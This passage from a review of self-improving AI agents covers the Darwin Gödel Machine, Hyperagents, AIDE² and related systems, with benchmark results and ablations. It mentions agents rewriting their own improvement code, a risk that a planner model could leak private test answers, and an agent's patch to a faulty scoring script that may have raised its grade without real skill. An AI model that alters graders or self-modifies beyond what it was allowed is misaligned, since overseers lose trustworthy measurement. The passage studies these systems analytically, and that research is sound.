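Xunjian Yin and colleagues followed in 2024 with the Gödel Agent, a single agent that solves tasks and also rewrites itself. According to *Self-Improvements in Modern Agentic Systems* (2026), it rewrites itself by monkey patching, which means replacing parts of a program in memory while the program runs. *Hyper Algorithm Design Agent* (2026) points out that the agent's modification procedure is also editable.

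Both systems could therefore edit much of their own code. But an agent can get better at its tasks without getting better at editing agents, just as a person can get better at reading comprehension without learning to rewrite software.

### How the Darwin Gödel Machine works

Zhang, Hu and colleagues (2025) avoid this problem in *Darwin Gödel Machine* by making the task itself programming. Their system, DGM, replaces the Gödel machine's proofs with tests.

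The system begins with one deliberately simple agent, which runs on a frozen model, Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet, and has two tools. One runs shell commands. The other views, creates or overwrites whole files, so the agent has to rewrite an entire file to change one line with this tool. This agent is the first entry in an archive, and the system adds its descendants over 80 rounds.

Each round starts with the choice of a parent from the archive. An agent's chance of selection is proportional to

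wᵢ = 1/(1 + e^(−10(αᵢ − 0.5))) × 1/(1 + nᵢ),

where αᵢ is the share of benchmark tasks it solved and nᵢ is how many of its children can still edit code. An agent that solves half its tasks and has no children gets a weight of 0.5, and one that solves a fifth gets 0.047. Once the better agent has nine working children, its weight is down to 0.05, so the two are about equally likely. No imperfect agent's chance ever falls to zero.

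A second model, OpenAI's o1, then decides what to improve. It reads the parent's code, the log of a task the parent failed, the parent's attempted fix, and the benchmark's private tests with their results. It describes one improvement as a GitHub issue, the kind of request programmers file on a shared project. The prompt also contains design advice from the researchers, such as keeping tools general enough for any project. Giving o1 the private tests seems risky because it could include answers in its suggestions, but Zhang and colleagues inspected the logs and code changes by hand and found no sign of this.

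The parent receives the issue and edits its own code to resolve it, producing a child. The system tests the child on 10 tasks to check that it can still edit code. On SWE-bench Verified, a set of real bug reports from open-source Python projects, a child that passes gets 50 more tasks. If it solves over 40% of the 60 and ranks in the archive's top two, it gets another 140. On Polyglot, a set of 225 programming exercises in six languages, a child must solve over 40% of the first 10 tasks to get the next 50.

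The archive keeps every child that runs and can still edit code, even if it scores worse than its parent. About half of all children (51.3% in the SWE-bench run) met both conditions.

### What it gained

The best agent solved 50.0% of its SWE-bench tasks, compared with 20.0% for the starting agent. On the 50 Polyglot tasks, the score rose from 14.0% to 38.0%. Three Polyglot runs averaged 40.7% with a standard deviation of 2.3 points, so at least the Polyglot result is repeatable.

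These scores come from tasks the search used, so selection probably inflates them. On the full Polyglot set, most of which the search never used, the score rose from 14.2% to 30.7%. The starting agent did equally well on both sets, so the 50 tasks don't appear to have been easier, and the drop from 38.0% to 30.7% is probably mostly due to selection. The 200 SWE-bench tasks have a different weakness, since they all come from three projects (Django, Sphinx and Astropy).

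Zhang and colleagues also ran versions with one part changed:

| Version | SWE-bench (%) | Polyglot, 50 tasks (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Starting agent | 20.0 | 14.0 |
| Full DGM | 50.0 | 38.0 |
| Always edits the best agent so far | 39.7 | 30.0 |
| Starting agent does all the editing | 39.0 | 28.0 |
| Keeps only the latest working agent | 23.0 | 14.0 |

The fourth row matters most because it shows the results when the editor never improves. A fixed editor still produced about three fifths of the gain on each benchmark. The remaining two fifths, 11 points on SWE-bench and 5 of 50 tasks on Polyglot, are the evidence that self-editing helped. A plausible explanation is that an editor that can change a few lines at a time is less likely to break its own code than one that overwrites files. With the fixed editor, only 32.5% of child agents could still edit code.

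I put moderate weight on this comparison. Zhang and colleagues report repeat runs for the full system but not for the reduced versions. They also gave the versions the same number of rounds, not the same budget. A run of the full system on SWE-bench took about two weeks and cost about $22,000, while each of the two main reduced versions cost about $10,000. The comparison also differs slightly from the swap test that Chen and colleagues propose, because Zhang and colleagues never ran the later editors on the starting code to compare them with the first editor.

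The archive made an even larger difference. It lets the DGM return to an earlier agent after a bad edit. The version without it had to build on its latest working agent, however poor, and barely improved. This is consistent with El and colleagues' result, in which a meta-agent did better without its own earlier designs to read, because the DGM's archive supplies starting points rather than reading material. The lineage of the winning SWE-bench agent included two agents, at rounds 4 and 56, that scored below their parents. A system that always edits its best agent would probably have abandoned both.

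The Self-Improving Coding Agent (SICA), a slightly earlier system by Maxime Robeyns, Martin Szummer and Laurence Aitchison, worked roughly by always editing the best agent. *Hierarchical Self-Improvement* (2026) describes a loop in which the best agent so far becomes the meta-agent and edits its own full codebase. *Recursive Self-Improvement on a Budget* (2026) reports that SICA's score rose from 17% to 53% on a random subset of SWE-bench Verified. SICA and the DGM were tested on different tasks, so their final scores don't show which method is better.

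### What the agent added to itself

The code changes that led to the best SWE-bench agent are public, and they are easy to follow:

- It began checking its own patches. If a patch was empty or changed only test files, it tried again, up to three attempts in all.
- It gave its file viewer the option of showing a range of lines instead of the whole file.
- It replaced the command that overwrote files with one that swaps an exact piece of text for another, and that refuses if the text is missing or appears more than once.
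- When a conversation grew too long for the model, it summarised the older messages and carried on.
- It produced up to three candidate patches, ran the project's existing tests on each and chose the best.
- It began showing later attempts the earlier patches and their test results.

These are changes to a reasoning architecture by the tests set out at the start. The last two are the clearest cases because they turn a single attempt into a process of generating, testing and comparing.

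None of it would surprise a working programmer, and some of it was already partly in place. The first change in the lineage shows that the code already had functions for running a project's tests, scoring the results and breaking ties between candidates, but the main routine made just one attempt and didn't use them. The agent worked out that it should connect them, which is useful engineering but a smaller step than inventing the procedure.

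The value of these features depends heavily on the model. When Zhang and colleagues put Claude 3.7 Sonnet into the SWE-bench agents, the starting agent scored 19.0% and the evolved one 59.5%, a bigger gain than with the original model. With o3-mini, the scores were 23.0% and 33.0%. The agent that evolved on Polyglot, using o3-mini to solve the tasks, improved other models' scores much less. On the full benchmark, it raised Claude 3.5 Sonnet from 32.0% to 33.3% and Claude 3.7 Sonnet from 35.6% to 36.8%. Much of its original gain probably came from correcting o3-mini's particular failures.

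Transfer between benchmarks was also uneven. The agent evolved on SWE-bench scored 28.9% on Polyglot, about twice the starting score and close to the score of the agent evolved on Polyglot. The Polyglot agent scored 24.5% on SWE-bench, up from 20.0% at the start.

### Why the result is about coding

The DGM does not measure skill at self-improvement separately. It assumes that an agent that gets better at fixing other people's software will also get better at editing its own. This is reasonable for a coding agent, because its own software is one more repository with an issue to resolve. The assumption would not hold for a system that evolved to write poetry, because writing better poems would not make it better at editing its code.

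The assumption also fails in a more practical way. Zhang, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Hyperagents*, ran the original DGM on predicting whether conferences had accepted research papers, and its median test score over five runs was 0.0. The score was 0.590 after they rewrote the instruction step by hand for that task. (The zero is partly an artefact, since the starting agent scored nothing simply because its answers were in the wrong format.)

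The DGM could edit the agent's prompts, tools and workflow, but not the model's weights, the benchmark, the rules for choosing parents and keeping children, or that instruction step, in which o1 decides what to improve. The last of these limits the claim because the self-editing agent implements a plan from a different model, which works from a prompt that people wrote. The agent gets better at implementing o1's plans, but nothing in the loop improves o1's planning. Zhang and colleagues say they see no fundamental obstacle to having the agent diagnose itself, and that they used o1 because it reasoned better than the other models available at the time.

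### Choosing parents by their descendants

A good score today doesn't guarantee good descendants, which is the mismatch that Wang and colleagues found and built the Huxley-Gödel Machine (HGM) to address. The HGM judges an agent by its clade, meaning the agent and everything descended from it. It adds up the successes S and failures F of the whole clade, draws a random number from the distribution

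Beta(κ(1 + S), κ(1 + F)),

and favours agents with high draws. The constant κ controls how much the draws vary, so that agents with little evidence still get a turn. Suppose agent A solves 12 of 20 tasks, but A and its descendants together solve only 42 of 120. Agent B solves 9 of 20, and its clade solves 64 of 120. If both have equally many children, the DGM picks A about twice as often as B. The HGM nearly always prefers B.

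The true value of a clade would depend on descendants that don't exist yet, so the HGM has to estimate it from the ones that do. Wang and colleagues prove that, under certain assumptions, a system using the true value could reproduce the decisions of a Gödel machine, an ideal that the HGM only approximates.

On 60 SWE-bench tasks, the HGM's agent solved 34, the DGM's 32 and SICA's 30. The two-task lead over the DGM is no evidence that the HGM's selection rule is better. The saving in compute is more convincing, since the HGM used 512 hours and the DGM used 1,231.

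Liu, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Mendel Gödel Machine*, keep the HGM's selection rule and change what the editor reads. Earlier systems showed the editor one failed attempt. Theirs can also show it two attempts by the same agent on different tasks, which helps to separate a recurring weakness from bad luck, or attempts by two agents from different lineages on the same task. With the open model Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, and 200 task evaluations and 24 self-edits for each method, the results were:

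| Test | Starting agent (%) | HGM (%) | Mendel Gödel Machine (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| SWE-bench, search tasks | 68.3 | 73.3 | 78.3 |
| Polyglot, search tasks | 50.8 | 77.9 | 93.2 |
| SWE-bench Pro, after evolving on Polyglot | 16.7 | 13.3 | 26.7 |
| SWE-bench Multilingual, after evolving on Polyglot | 41.7 | 43.3 | 55.0 |

The last two rows are more interesting because neither method had used those benchmarks. The HGM's large gain on Polyglot almost disappeared on other software tasks, while the newer method kept about a quarter of its gain. This fits Lee and colleagues' result that a designer does far better when it can read what happened in earlier runs. But cost limited the number of independent runs, so it's hard to say how much of the gap between the methods would remain over many repeats.

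### Editing in the middle of a task

All of these systems edit themselves before the test, but the agent in *Live-SWE-agent* (Xia, Wang and colleagues, 2025) does so while working on the task. It starts from mini-SWE-agent, a program of about 100 lines that can only run shell commands. After each step, the harness adds a message asking the model to reflect on its progress and decide whether a new tool would help. If so, the model writes a script and uses it from then on, revising it as it learns more about the problem.

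Some of the tools are quite specific. While working on a library catalogue program, the agent wrote a script that turns MARC files, a format for bibliographic records, into readable text. Others are general, including a search-and-replace editor that warns the model when it can't find the text to replace. The DGM took several generations to reach a similar tool, while Live-SWE-agent writes one on the spot. But Live-SWE-agent ran on newer models, whose training data presumably already included the idea.

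Across all 500 tasks of SWE-bench Verified, the tools raised the score by 3 to 5 percentage points with each of four models. The best result was 77.4% with Gemini 3 Pro, compared with 74.2% for mini-SWE-agent, a plain 100-line agent, using the same model. On a 50-task subset with Claude 4.5 Sonnet, the agent solved 62% of tasks without tool-making, 64% when only the opening prompt mentioned it, and 76% when it was reminded after every step. That reminder, which people wrote, seems to account for most of the gain on this small sample.

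Self-modification can make a weak model perform worse. GPT-5-Nano fell from 44% to 14% on the same 50 tasks because it often misunderstood what the tools were for and got stuck in a loop.

Xia and colleagues compare their agent with the earlier systems on the 60 shared tasks, where it scored 65.0% against the HGM's 56.7% without any prior search. However, the agent discards the tools it builds after each task, and the loop that runs it doesn't change. Xia and colleagues suggest saving useful tools for later tasks.

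### Against agents that people built

When Zhang and colleagues ran their comparison in April 2025, OpenHands with CodeAct was the best open-source agent whose results the SWE-bench team had checked. It solved 51.0% of the same 200 tasks, two more than the DGM's agent, which solved 50.0%. On Polyglot, the DGM's agent did far better than Aider, a popular coding assistant that people had tuned on that benchmark for about a year. Closed commercial agents were still ahead on SWE-bench, but later systems have narrowed the gap further. The HGM's agent, which evolved with GPT-5 mini, matched the best officially checked hand-built agents on SWE-bench Lite when it ran on GPT-5.

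The strongest result against a hand-built agent comes from research tasks rather than bug fixing. In an eight-day run, Srikanth and colleagues tried 99 rewrites of a simple research agent and accepted seven, raising its score on private test data from 0.703 to 0.778. Their company's production agent, which people had developed over two years, scored 0.749. The final agent also matched or beat the production agent on four outside benchmarks, including one on weather forecasting, which was unlike any task used in the search for rewrites. Two further runs produced two and four accepted rewrites, so the first run's progress was not a one-off.

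In that run, the production agent, running on Claude Opus 4.7, wrote every revision to another agent, which ran on Gemini 3 Flash. The two share the same basic design, but the editor stayed as people had built it, so this was not fully a case of an agent editing itself.

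## Agents that rewrite the procedure that improves them

In the Darwin Gödel Machine (DGM), agents edited their own code, but a second model decided what to edit, following a prompt that people had written. In Srikanth and colleagues' eight-day run, the editor stayed as people had built it. Two projects from 2026 allow the editor itself to change. Hyperagents, by researchers at Meta and several universities, lets a system edit the code that does the editing. In AIDE², the system used in the eight-day run, one of the improved agents later took over the job of making improvements.

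### A meta-agent that can edit itself

A hyperagent puts the task agent and the meta-agent in one editable program, so the meta-agent can edit itself as well as the task agent.

Zhang and colleagues deliberately started with simple agents. The first task agent calls a language model once and returns the reply. The first meta-agent has tools for running shell commands and editing files, and a one-line instruction to modify any part of the codebase. It also gets the location of earlier results and the number of rounds left.

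Their system, DGM-H, keeps the DGM's archive and its preference for parents that score well and have few working children. The difference is in how a parent a produces a child a′:

- **DGM:** a′ = a.modify(a, instruction), where the instruction comes from a fixed step that people designed.
- **DGM-H:** a′ = a.modify(a, archive), where the parent's own meta-agent reads the archive and decides what to change.
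- **Ablation with a fixed meta-agent:** a′ = a₀.modify(a, archive), where the original meta-agent a₀ does all the editing.

The child agent then tries a few tasks, and the full set if it does well enough. It joins the archive if its code runs. The system cannot edit the language model, the tests or, in the main experiments, the rule for picking parents.

### What the system achieved

In each run of the main experiment, the system had 100 rounds to improve at two unrelated tasks at once. One was to read a machine-learning paper and predict whether a conference had accepted it. The other was to write reward functions, the formulas that score a simulated four-legged robot's movements while it learns. The system practised by writing a reward for walking forward, and was finally tested on writing one for getting the robot's torso as high as possible. Claude 4.5 Sonnet made the edits and GPT-4o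 judged the papers.

Zhang and colleagues ran each method five times. The table gives the median score on held-out tests, with a 95% confidence interval in brackets.

| Method | Paper review | Robot reward design |
|---|---|---|
| Starting agent | 0.0 | 0.060 |
| DGM-H | 0.710 (0.590–0.750) | 0.372 (0.355–0.436) |
| Fixed meta-agent | 0.0 (0.0–0.130) | 0.213 (0.180–0.348) |
| No archive | 0.0 (0.0–0.560) | 0.116 (0.0–0.348) |
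| DGM as built for coding | 0.0 (0.0–0.510) | 0.0 (0.0–0.090) |
| DGM customised by hand | 0.590 (0.570–0.650) | 0.348 (0.305–0.385) |

With only five runs, an interval of this kind spans the worst run to the best, so every DGM-H run beat every run of both ablations on both jobs. That is about as clear as a five-run comparison can be, and it suggests that the archive and the editable meta-agent both mattered.

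The gain on paper review overstates how much the agent's reviewing improved, though. The starting agent scored 0.0 because of a formatting failure. About half the papers had been accepted, judging by a version that accepted 99% of them and was right 49% of the time. An agent that learned the format and always answered "accept" would therefore score about 0.5, so only the remaining 0.2 or so reflects reviewing skill. A reviewer prompt written by people for an earlier project, *The AI Scientist-v2*, scored 0.630 on the same test. With 100 test papers, the margin of error is around 0.09 either way, so DGM-H's lead over that prompt is suggestive at best.

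In the robot test, a reward for height alone makes the robot stand as tall as it can, which scores 0.348. The hand-customised DGM's median score is also 0.348, and its agents often got stuck on standing tall. DGM-H almost always wrote rewards that made the robot jump.

Even so, DGM-H's lead over the hand-customised DGM was not statistically significant on either job. The editable meta-agent seems to have done the work of adapting to each new domain that people otherwise did, which is valuable, but these results don't show that it did this better than they did. On coding, which the DGM's fixed step was designed for, the two systems performed about equally. DGM-H went from 0.084 to 0.267 on the full Polyglot benchmark, and the DGM from 0.142 to 0.307.

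### Measuring the improver

A better task agent isn't proof of a better meta-agent, because a poor editor can get lucky over 100 rounds. Zhang and colleagues therefore define a measure of the editor itself, improvement@k, or imp@k:

imp@k(M, A, G, T) = max Evaluate(A′, T) − Evaluate(A, T).

Here M is a meta-agent, A is a starting task agent, G is the search algorithm and T is a set of tasks. M stays frozen while it produces up to k new task agents from A and its descendants, and the maximum is over those agents A′. In practice the researchers choose the agent that performs best on validation tasks and report its gain on separate test tasks.

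The experiment used k = 50 and a task that none of the systems had practised, grading solutions to olympiad mathematics problems. The grader gives each solution one of four marks (0, 1, 6 or 7), and its score is how often it agrees with human experts.

From each earlier DGM-H run they took one hyperagent to transfer. They chose it by its descendants rather than its own score, an idea close to the Huxley-Gödel Machine's. The growth score of agent i is

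G(i) = average over descendants j of (αⱼ − αᵢ) × 0.6^d(i, j),

where α is an agent's score and d(i, j) is the number of generations between the two. A child that gains 0.2 adds 0.12 to the average's numerator, and a great-grandchild with the same gain adds only 0.043. The discount favours agents whose edits pay off quickly, for which they more plausibly deserve the credit.

The transferred hyperagents scored 0.0 on grading at first, then reached a median of 0.630 within 50 rounds. To find out which half of the program was responsible, Zhang and colleagues sorted the earlier code changes by file and carried over only some of them:

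| What the researchers carried over | imp@50 in each of five runs | Median |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 0.00, 0.01, 0.00, 0.00, 0.13 | 0.000 |
| Task agent only | 0.56, 0.10, 0.00, 0.00, 0.19 | 0.100 |
| Meta-agent only | 0.66, 0.63, 0.57, 0.55, 0.62 | 0.620 |
| Both | 0.63, 0.63, 0.60, 0.54, 0.63 | 0.630 |

The meta-agent accounts for nearly all of the benefit. Comparing "nothing" with "meta-agent only" is also very close to the swap test that Chen and colleagues propose, because both conditions have the same starting task agent, number of rounds and held-out tasks, and differ only in the meta-agent. The worst run with an evolved meta-agent (0.55) beat the best run with the original one (0.13). However, an evolved meta-agent may make more model calls per round, up to a time limit, and Zhang and colleagues leave a comparison at equal compute to future work.

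This is probably the best evidence so far that an agent can rewrite its improvement procedure into a better one, but how much it shows depends on how bad the original was. The original meta-agent had a one-line instruction, and in four of five runs it spent 50 rounds without getting the task agent to produce more than a few usable grades. Much of the 0.62 score may come from checking the results and correcting an answer format that was wrong every time. The evolved meta-agents did go well beyond that fix, since their score is close to the 0.670 that ProofAutoGrader, the hand-written grader published with the benchmark, gets on the same test. But the experiment didn't test them against a better first meta-agent, which a competent engineer could have written in an afternoon.

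Agents from the hand-customised DGM runs transferred badly, with a median imp@50 of 0.0. Zhang and colleagues attribute this to the customisation, which helped only in the domains that people had adapted it for.

Zhang and colleagues also tested whether improvements compound, with earlier gains in editing skill making later gains larger. They let the transferred hyperagents keep editing themselves for 200 rounds on grading. These agents reached a median score of 0.640, compared with 0.610 for hyperagents that started from scratch, and the difference was not statistically significant. The transferred agents' head start had therefore mostly disappeared by the end. They suggest that further gains may have been harder because scores were already high, but the results are equally compatible with no compounding. Progress in their experiments levelled off within a few hundred rounds, possibly because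 the set of tasks never changed.

A final experiment combined a transferred meta-agent with ProofAutoGrader as the task agent. After 200 rounds, the grader's accuracy on the full benchmark rose from 0.561 to 0.601. Most of the gain came from giving middle marks more often to nearly complete or partly correct solutions, which the original grader tended to mark as either right or worthless.

### What the meta-agents wrote for themselves

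Zhang and colleagues read the code that the meta-agents had added to themselves without being asked for any particular feature. The code contained several mechanisms, most of which would look familiar to anyone who has run a long series of experiments.

The first meta-agent had access to earlier results but no instruction to use them. Later versions gained a function that scans recent result files, counts successes and failures, and puts a summary in the meta-agent's own prompt.

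The performance tracker saves every generation's score to a file, with its domain and the time. It also calculates a trend, which is the average of the last five scores minus the average of the five before them. A positive trend means recent changes are helping. Averaging is sensible because single scores are so noisy.

Persistent memory is a file of notes that later generations can read. In one run, the notes recorded that the paper reviewer in generation 55 was 63% accurate but rejected too many good papers. Generation 64 was 61% accurate with a better balance, and generation 66 fell to 52% because it accepted almost everything. The meta-agent attributed the drop to an overcorrection in generation 65 and planned a new version with specific triggers for rejection and a rule that borderline papers fail. The notes include a hypothesis about why a change went wrong, which the simple archive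 of code and scores does not.

Other additions concern the search as a whole. One version recommends fundamental changes when more than five rounds remain and safe fixes when two or fewer remain. Another checks whether a classifier gives the same answer nearly every time. This check flagged the reviewer that accepted 99% of papers, and accuracy rose to 63% after the next corrections. The system also replaced instructions telling the reviewer to be rigorous and critical, which had worked unreliably, with a checklist of weaknesses followed by a decision rule. It recorded the lesson as "use structured processes, not attitude instructions".

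These changes are higher-order by the tests set out at the start, because they persist and alter how the system makes its next change. But Zhang and colleagues credit the tracker and the memory with the transfer result based on reading the code, and they never tested the system with either one removed. The simplest addition, reading the results before editing, might account for most of the transfer.

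In a side experiment, Zhang and colleagues also let the system rewrite its rule for picking parents, which started as random choice. In every run the meta-agent soon wrote a version of the upper confidence bound, the kind of formula that Liu and colleagues used to choose among their 16 agents. Averaged over the two jobs, the median test score was 0.428 with random choice, 0.491 with the agents' rules and 0.532 with the human-designed rule. None of these differences was statistically significant. Some of the agents' rules had accumulated bonuses for diversity, recency and elite performance, and Zhang and colleagues suspect that the extra complexity made those rules fragile.

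### A good result from a bad improver

Telling a good editor from a lucky one is a general problem. *Learning from Revision Consequences* (Feng, Huang and colleagues, 2026) measures it in agents that keep a library of written skills, such as how to search a house for an object. A separate document, the meta-skill, governs how the agent finds and revises those skills. Earlier methods judged a change to the meta-skill by the outcome of the search that followed, but that outcome also depends on the skills, history and task that the search started from.

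Their method, HMED, goes back and reruns the search. It restores the state x from which a revision arose and continues from there twice, once with the old meta-skill m and once with the revised one m′:

Δ(x) = g(S(x, m′)) − g(S(x, m)),

where S is the continued search and g is its best improvement. HMED repeats this from one other state, averages the two differences, and adopts the revision only if the average is positive.

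Feng and colleagues checked whether the usual outcome and the rerun pointed the same way for revisions by agents running Qwen3-32B. On ALFWorld, a simulated household in text, the two disagreed in 15 of 33 cases, leaving out ties. On ScienceWorld, a set of simulated science experiments, they disagreed in 18 of 24. The ALFWorld rate is about what chance would produce. Some of the disagreement must be noise in the reruns, which lasted only two steps each in the run they describe in detail. Still, if the usual outcome were a good guide to an improver's quality, it should agree with a direct comparison well over half the time.

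Feng and colleagues tested whether the learned procedures were generally useful by freezing each one, emptying the skill library and running a new round of discovery. On ALFWorld with Qwen3-32B, the agent then succeeded on 50.4% of new tasks, compared with 49.3% for a method that evolves the meta-skill from ordinary outcomes and 42.5% for one that revises only the task skills. Learning the improvement procedure therefore seems to have helped by about eight points. Using more careful comparisons instead of ordinary outcomes accounts for about one of those points, a difference too small to be sure of from three runs.

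### The two loops of AIDE²

Srikanth and colleagues work for Weco AI, which sells a research agent. Such an agent starts with some code and a way to measure the code's quality, then tries one change after another. AIDE² runs that process at two levels.

In the inner loop, a research agent a works on a task t, such as training a model to predict a quantity. Each new solution depends on the earlier ones and their public scores:

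xᵢ = a(Xᵢ₋₁, r_pub(Xᵢ₋₁)),

where Xᵢ₋₁ is the list of solutions so far. The agent stops when it has spent a fixed number of dollars, which covers both its model calls and the cost of running its solutions. It then submits one solution, x̂ₜ. The agent's grade is the average private score of its submissions over all T tasks, on data it never sees:

g(a) = (1/T) Σₜ r_priv(x̂ₜ).

The outer loop applies the same idea with agents in place of solutions:

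aₖ = a_out(Aₖ₋₁, g(Aₖ₋₁)).

The outer agent a_out reads the list Aₖ₋₁ of earlier research agents and their grades, then rewrites the code of the best one. If the new agent gets a higher grade than all earlier ones, a_out edits it next.

The fixed dollar budget prevents an agent from raising its grade by spending more, which was a weakness of several earlier comparisons. Separating public from private scores also helped, since about a quarter of the rewrites that the system graded and rejected had beaten the best agent on the public score but lost to it on the private one.

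One of the three task families is harness engineering, in which the research agent improves another agent's prompts, context and feedback. The grade therefore measures some of the skill that the outer loop needs, much as the DGM's coding tasks did.

The starting agent, AIDE₀, is a simplified version of an older Weco agent and always builds on its highest-scoring solution. The seven accepted rewrites came at steps 2, 6, 28, 39, 47, 63 and 85, and raised the best grade from 0.703 to 0.778, compared with 0.749 for Weco's production agent. The best of many noisy grades is likely to be somewhat too high, so the tests on outside benchmarks matter more. The table compares the starting agent, the best agents at steps 47 and 85, and the production agent, with standard errors.

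| Benchmark | Start | Step 47 | Step 85 | Production agent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ALE-Bench (optimisation contests) | 1536 ± 33 | 1713 ± 26 | 1790 ± 9 | 1511 ± 35 |
| MLE-Bench (machine-learning contests) | 0.678 ± 0.006 | 0.730 ± 0.005 | 0.722 ± 0.011 | 0.708 ± 0.007 |
| WeatherBench 2 (forecasting) | 0.262 ± 0.205 | 0.798 ± 0.003 | 0.793 ± 0.005 | 0.404 ± 0.193 |
| FML-Bench (research codebases, %) | 15.0 ± 0.9 | 19.7 ± 1.2 | 19.9 ± 1.1 | 19.6 ± 1.0 |

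The final agent clearly beat the production agent on two of the four evaluations. On the other two, MLE-Bench and FML-Bench, its lead is about the size of the standard error or smaller. The production agent was a weak baseline on ALE-Bench, where it scored slightly below the simple starting agent. The weather result is striking but comes from a single task. Both evolved agents found the same family of changes to the forecasting code on all three attempts, while the production agent found something comparable at most once.

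### What changed in the final agent

The final agent, AIDE₈₅, differs from its ancestor mainly in how it searches and what it remembers.

AIDE₀ keeps refining its current best solution, so nearly all its solutions descend from one early draft. AIDE₈₅ writes drafts under five labels, among them conservative, aggressive rewrite and ensemble, and each solution inherits its parent's label. On 70% of steps it picks a label using the upper confidence bound, and on the rest it picks at random with a bias towards labels that have scored well. It then builds on the best solution under that label. Every fifth step, it instead tries to improve the best solution overall in the style of a different label. This lets it move on from an approach that has stopped improving without discarding its best work.

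AIDE₀ also pasted its whole history into every prompt, so prompts grew until some runs hit the model's limit and crashed. AIDE₈₅ instead uses a short summary of the original code and recent attempts. If at least 15% of its solutions have crashed, it adds as many as three recurring error messages as a warning. By the end of a run, its prompts were about one-seventh as long as AIDE₀'s on MLE-Bench and about one-fiftieth as long on ALE-Bench and FML-Bench. Shorter prompts allow more attempts under a dollar limit, which may explain a large part of the gain.

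Some of the other additions did little or nothing. One rule penalises solutions whose scores are far from the median of the leaders, to avoid lucky ones. When the researchers replayed it on the outside benchmarks, it never changed which solution the agent submitted. AIDE₈₅ also includes a patch for a faulty scoring script that, in one task, had marked every test case as failed whenever any of them failed. The repair was reasonable, but it may have raised the grade without making the agent a better researcher. Srikanth and colleagues say they don't know which components drive performance and which are leftovers.

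The rejected proposals included island populations from genetic algorithms, tournaments with a language model as judge, and majority votes over several solutions. Most of these are textbook methods, and the accepted changes are not much more unusual. The system's contribution was to find out which changes were worth their cost under a fixed budget. Majority votes never were, because the extra model calls used money that could have paid for more attempts.

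The new harness also helped models other than the one AIDE² used for testing. With $20 per attempt on ALE-Bench, Gemini 3 Flash in AIDE₈₅ scored 1858, while the much more expensive Claude Fable 5 in AIDE₀ scored 1796. The difference may be partly due to AIDE₀'s crashes, which cut short 48 runs in that experiment. On MLE-Bench, the new harness made no clear difference to Fable 5's performance.

### The ignition test

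The same outer agent, the production agent, made all seven rewrites in the main run. A fixed editor can produce a long series of improvements, as a human research team does, without the improvements making the editor any better. Gains can compound only if an improved agent is also better at making improvements, by enough to offset the next improvement being harder to find.

Srikanth and colleagues call their check on this the ignition test. They used AIDE₄₇, the best agent after 50 steps, as the outer agent for 50 more steps, and used the production agent in the same role for comparison. Each outer agent had three runs, all of which began by editing AIDE₄₇. The test repeats the swap test with a matched number of steps.

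The average final grade was 0.780 with AIDE₄₇ in charge and 0.782 with the production agent. The AIDE₄₇ runs came close to their final level after about 20 steps and the production agent's runs after about 40, which could mean that AIDE₄₇ is the faster improver. But the runs varied so much that Srikanth and colleagues call the test inconclusive on both final grade and speed, and claim only that AIDE₄₇ was not obviously worse.

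The main run had also ended at 0.778. If these tasks make it hard to score much above 0.78, two improvers of different quality would reach about the same score and differ only in speed. Speed is harder to measure because it depends on when a few lucky rewrites occur. The test involved six runs and 300 outer steps, which would take about 24 days at the main run's pace if the runs were done one after another. A decisive version would need many more runs, plus outside benchmarks for each final agent.

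The result looks much weaker than Hyperagents' 0.62 against 0.0, but the two experiments used very different baselines. Zhang and colleagues compared an evolved improver with a one-line prompt, while Srikanth and colleagues compared theirs with a product that people had developed over two years. Both results can be right. Agents can turn a crude improvement procedure into a decent one, but no experiment has yet shown them producing one clearly better than what skilled people build.

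### Why AIDE² did better than most entries in the Meta-Agent Challenge

In the Meta-Agent Challenge, only 5 of 39 pairings of a meta-agent and a domain beat the human-made baseline on average, yet AIDE² matched or beat a strong human-made agent on every benchmark. The two projects gave the designing agent very different conditions:

| | AIDE² | Meta-Agent Challenge |
|---|---|---|
| Time | 8 days | 12 or 24 hours |
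| Designer | A production research agent on Claude Opus 4.7 | General coding agents on many models, including Claude Opus 4.7 |
| Starting point | A simplified but working research agent | An empty template and code for calling the model |
| Feedback | A private grade for every working rewrite | Scores on practice tasks, when the designer asks for them |
| Final result | The agent with the best grade | Whatever draft is in place when time runs out |

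The designer's underlying model doesn't explain the gap, at least for the best entries. Claude Opus 4.7 entered the challenge in two domains and beat OpenHands in both and Terminus-2 in one, so its record is much closer to AIDE²'s than one would expect from 5 in 39.

Selection probably matters a lot. When AIDE² produces a broken agent, the agent gets no grade and the system goes back to the last good one, losing only one step. A designer in the challenge has to save its own good drafts and notice when a new one is worse, and Lu and colleagues found that designers often managed their time badly or stuck with a poor early idea. In ablations, the DGM and Hyperagents also made little progress when each new agent replaced the last. But choosing among finished runs would not have been enough, because even if someone had picked the best of the three runs in each pairing after seeing the test scores,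 only 9 of the 39 would have beaten the baseline's average.

The effects of time and budget are harder to separate from the effect of selection, because AIDE² used its eight days to propose 99 rewrites and grade the working ones on a whole set of tasks. A designer with 12 hours can't do that, and it also has a quota of model calls. For mathematics, science and programming, those calls went to a small model on a single GPU. In the challenge, longer runs scored better, but more requests for feedback didn't help much. Extra time may therefore help mainly when each test is thorough enough to tell a real improvement from a lucky one.

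The tasks also favoured AIDE². Its research agents can measure every solution they try, and a better search policy can use those measurements. A task agent answering a science question gets no such feedback, and none of the designers in the challenge beat a standard prompt on those questions. This fits Wang and colleagues' finding that rewriting the harness helps most when a task gives frequent feedback.

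AIDE² had a large head start. AIDE₀ already had a tree of solutions, separate steps for drafting, debugging and improving, and a reviewer that read the output of each experiment. People designed all of these parts, and the production agent shares the same basic architecture. The eight days therefore went into improving a design that had taken people years to reach, whereas the challenge required a new design, starting from an empty file, in a day or less.

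## Reasoning plans that a model makes for one problem

An agent that rewrites its own code keeps the versions that work and uses them on later tasks. A model can also plan how to reason about a single problem and discard the plan afterwards, as Live-SWE-agent does with the tools it writes. This approach needs no long search beforehand, and the plan can suit a problem that no harness designer expected.

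### Choosing from a list of 39

An early version of the idea came from Zhou, Pujara and colleagues (2024), in *Self-Discover*. They gave a language model 39 short descriptions of ways to think, which they took from earlier work. Some are strategies, such as breaking a problem into smaller parts, and others are questions, such as what assumptions the problem rests on. The model makes a plan in three calls:

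1. It reads a few example problems without answers and selects the descriptions that look useful.
2. It adapts them to the task, so that "break the problem into parts" might become "calculate each operation in order".
3. It turns the result into an ordered form with fields to fill in. A plan that a person wrote for another task shows it the format.

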